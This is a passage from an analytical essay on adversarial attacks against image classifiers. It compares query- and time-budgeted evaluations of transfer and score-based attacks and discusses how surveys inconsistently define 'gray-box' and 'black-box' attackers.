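The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and used an idea from the earlier *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. Most of its images probably transferred on the first query. If the others still took 2,317 queries each, an average of 117 implies that about 95% did. On this test, then, the surrogates were good enough to make most of the searching unnecessary, so a comparison of search methods is of little use for assessing an attacker who has them.

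Transfer attacks raise a similar problem with computing time. Papers usually compare them after the same number of gradient steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks, but one method's step can take much longer than another's. Suya and colleagues instead gave each of 11 attacks 30 minutes per batch of images. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, SMI-FGSM slightly outperformed MIDI-FGSM after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM is almost twice as fast and performed better when both had equal time.

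Forty steps, which they took as customary for targeted attacks, were also too few. MIDI-FGSM succeeded on less than 20% of images after 40 steps and on nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. The longer run still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, a more elaborate attack.

An attacker who can't query the target has no reliable way to tell when to stop. The images fooled the surrogates almost immediately, long before success on the target levelled off, so stopping then would lose most of the attack's potential success. Running for as long as possible isn't always best either, since success against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 peaked after about ten steps and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising. A few queries to the target would show when to stop, but the attack would then no longer be query-free.

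### Which attacks are gray-box?

Surveys have also given the older terms new and incompatible meanings. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses "grey-box" for transfer attacks. In that survey, a black-box attacker sees the target's labels or scores and may use them to build a substitute. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead calls query attacks "gray-box", because the attacker learns something directly from the target, and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks, which it describes as gaining no direct knowledge of the target.

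The table applies the definitions in each work to the same three attackers.

| Attacker | Guesmi and colleagues, 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries the target for scores or labels | Black-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
| Uses ready-made surrogates and sends no queries | Grey-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Trains a surrogate on the target's answers | Black-box | Gray-box | Black-box |

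Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from traditional usage, and they are right that a thousand answers from the target reveal something about it. But their definition of partial knowledge also covers the target's dataset. A transfer attacker whose surrogate was trained on that dataset should therefore be gray-box as well, although the survey classes transfer attacks as black-box.

The definition in Guesmi and colleagues' survey doesn't clearly classify the third row, where an attacker trains a substitute by querying the target and then transfers images from it. This fits their black-box category, but the final step is also what they call a grey-box attack. A reader who looks up "gray-box" to find the relevant defences could find material on either query attacks or transfer attacks. "Score-based" and "decision-based" are less ambiguous because they describe what a service returns,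 which anyone can check in its documentation.

### A short label or a list of assumptions

The three classes remain useful partly because they correspond to decisions a developer can make. A company chooses whether its service returns scores, and it can monitor or limit queries, but it cannot monitor what an attacker does with a surrogate model on their own computer. The names are also easy to apply, whereas the scheme in *SoK* requires judging whether the attacker has "enough" data, which depends on the task, and how much that data overlaps with a training set that the company may keep secret.

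However, attacks in the same class can differ more than attacks in different classes. All three attacks in the comparison with ODS-RGF were score-based, yet surrogates reduced Square Attack's queries about twentyfold. When Ilyas and colleagues gave their attacker one probability instead of a thousand, the median number of queries rose only about fourfold. Although the tests differ, their results make it hard to justify describing an attack by its use of scores without mentioning its use of surrogates.

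The four questions separate attackers who can query the model from those who can't, but they don't distinguish ten queries from ten million. They also leave out whether the attack is targeted, how large the perturbation may be and whether the service checks for near-duplicate queries.

The two approaches are easy to combine. A paper can call its attack score-based and also state that the attacker sees all 1,000 probabilities, has four surrogates trained on ImageNet and may send 10,000 queries per image. If the original comparison between ODS-RGF and Square Attack had included these details, readers could have seen that only one of the two attacks had surrogates.
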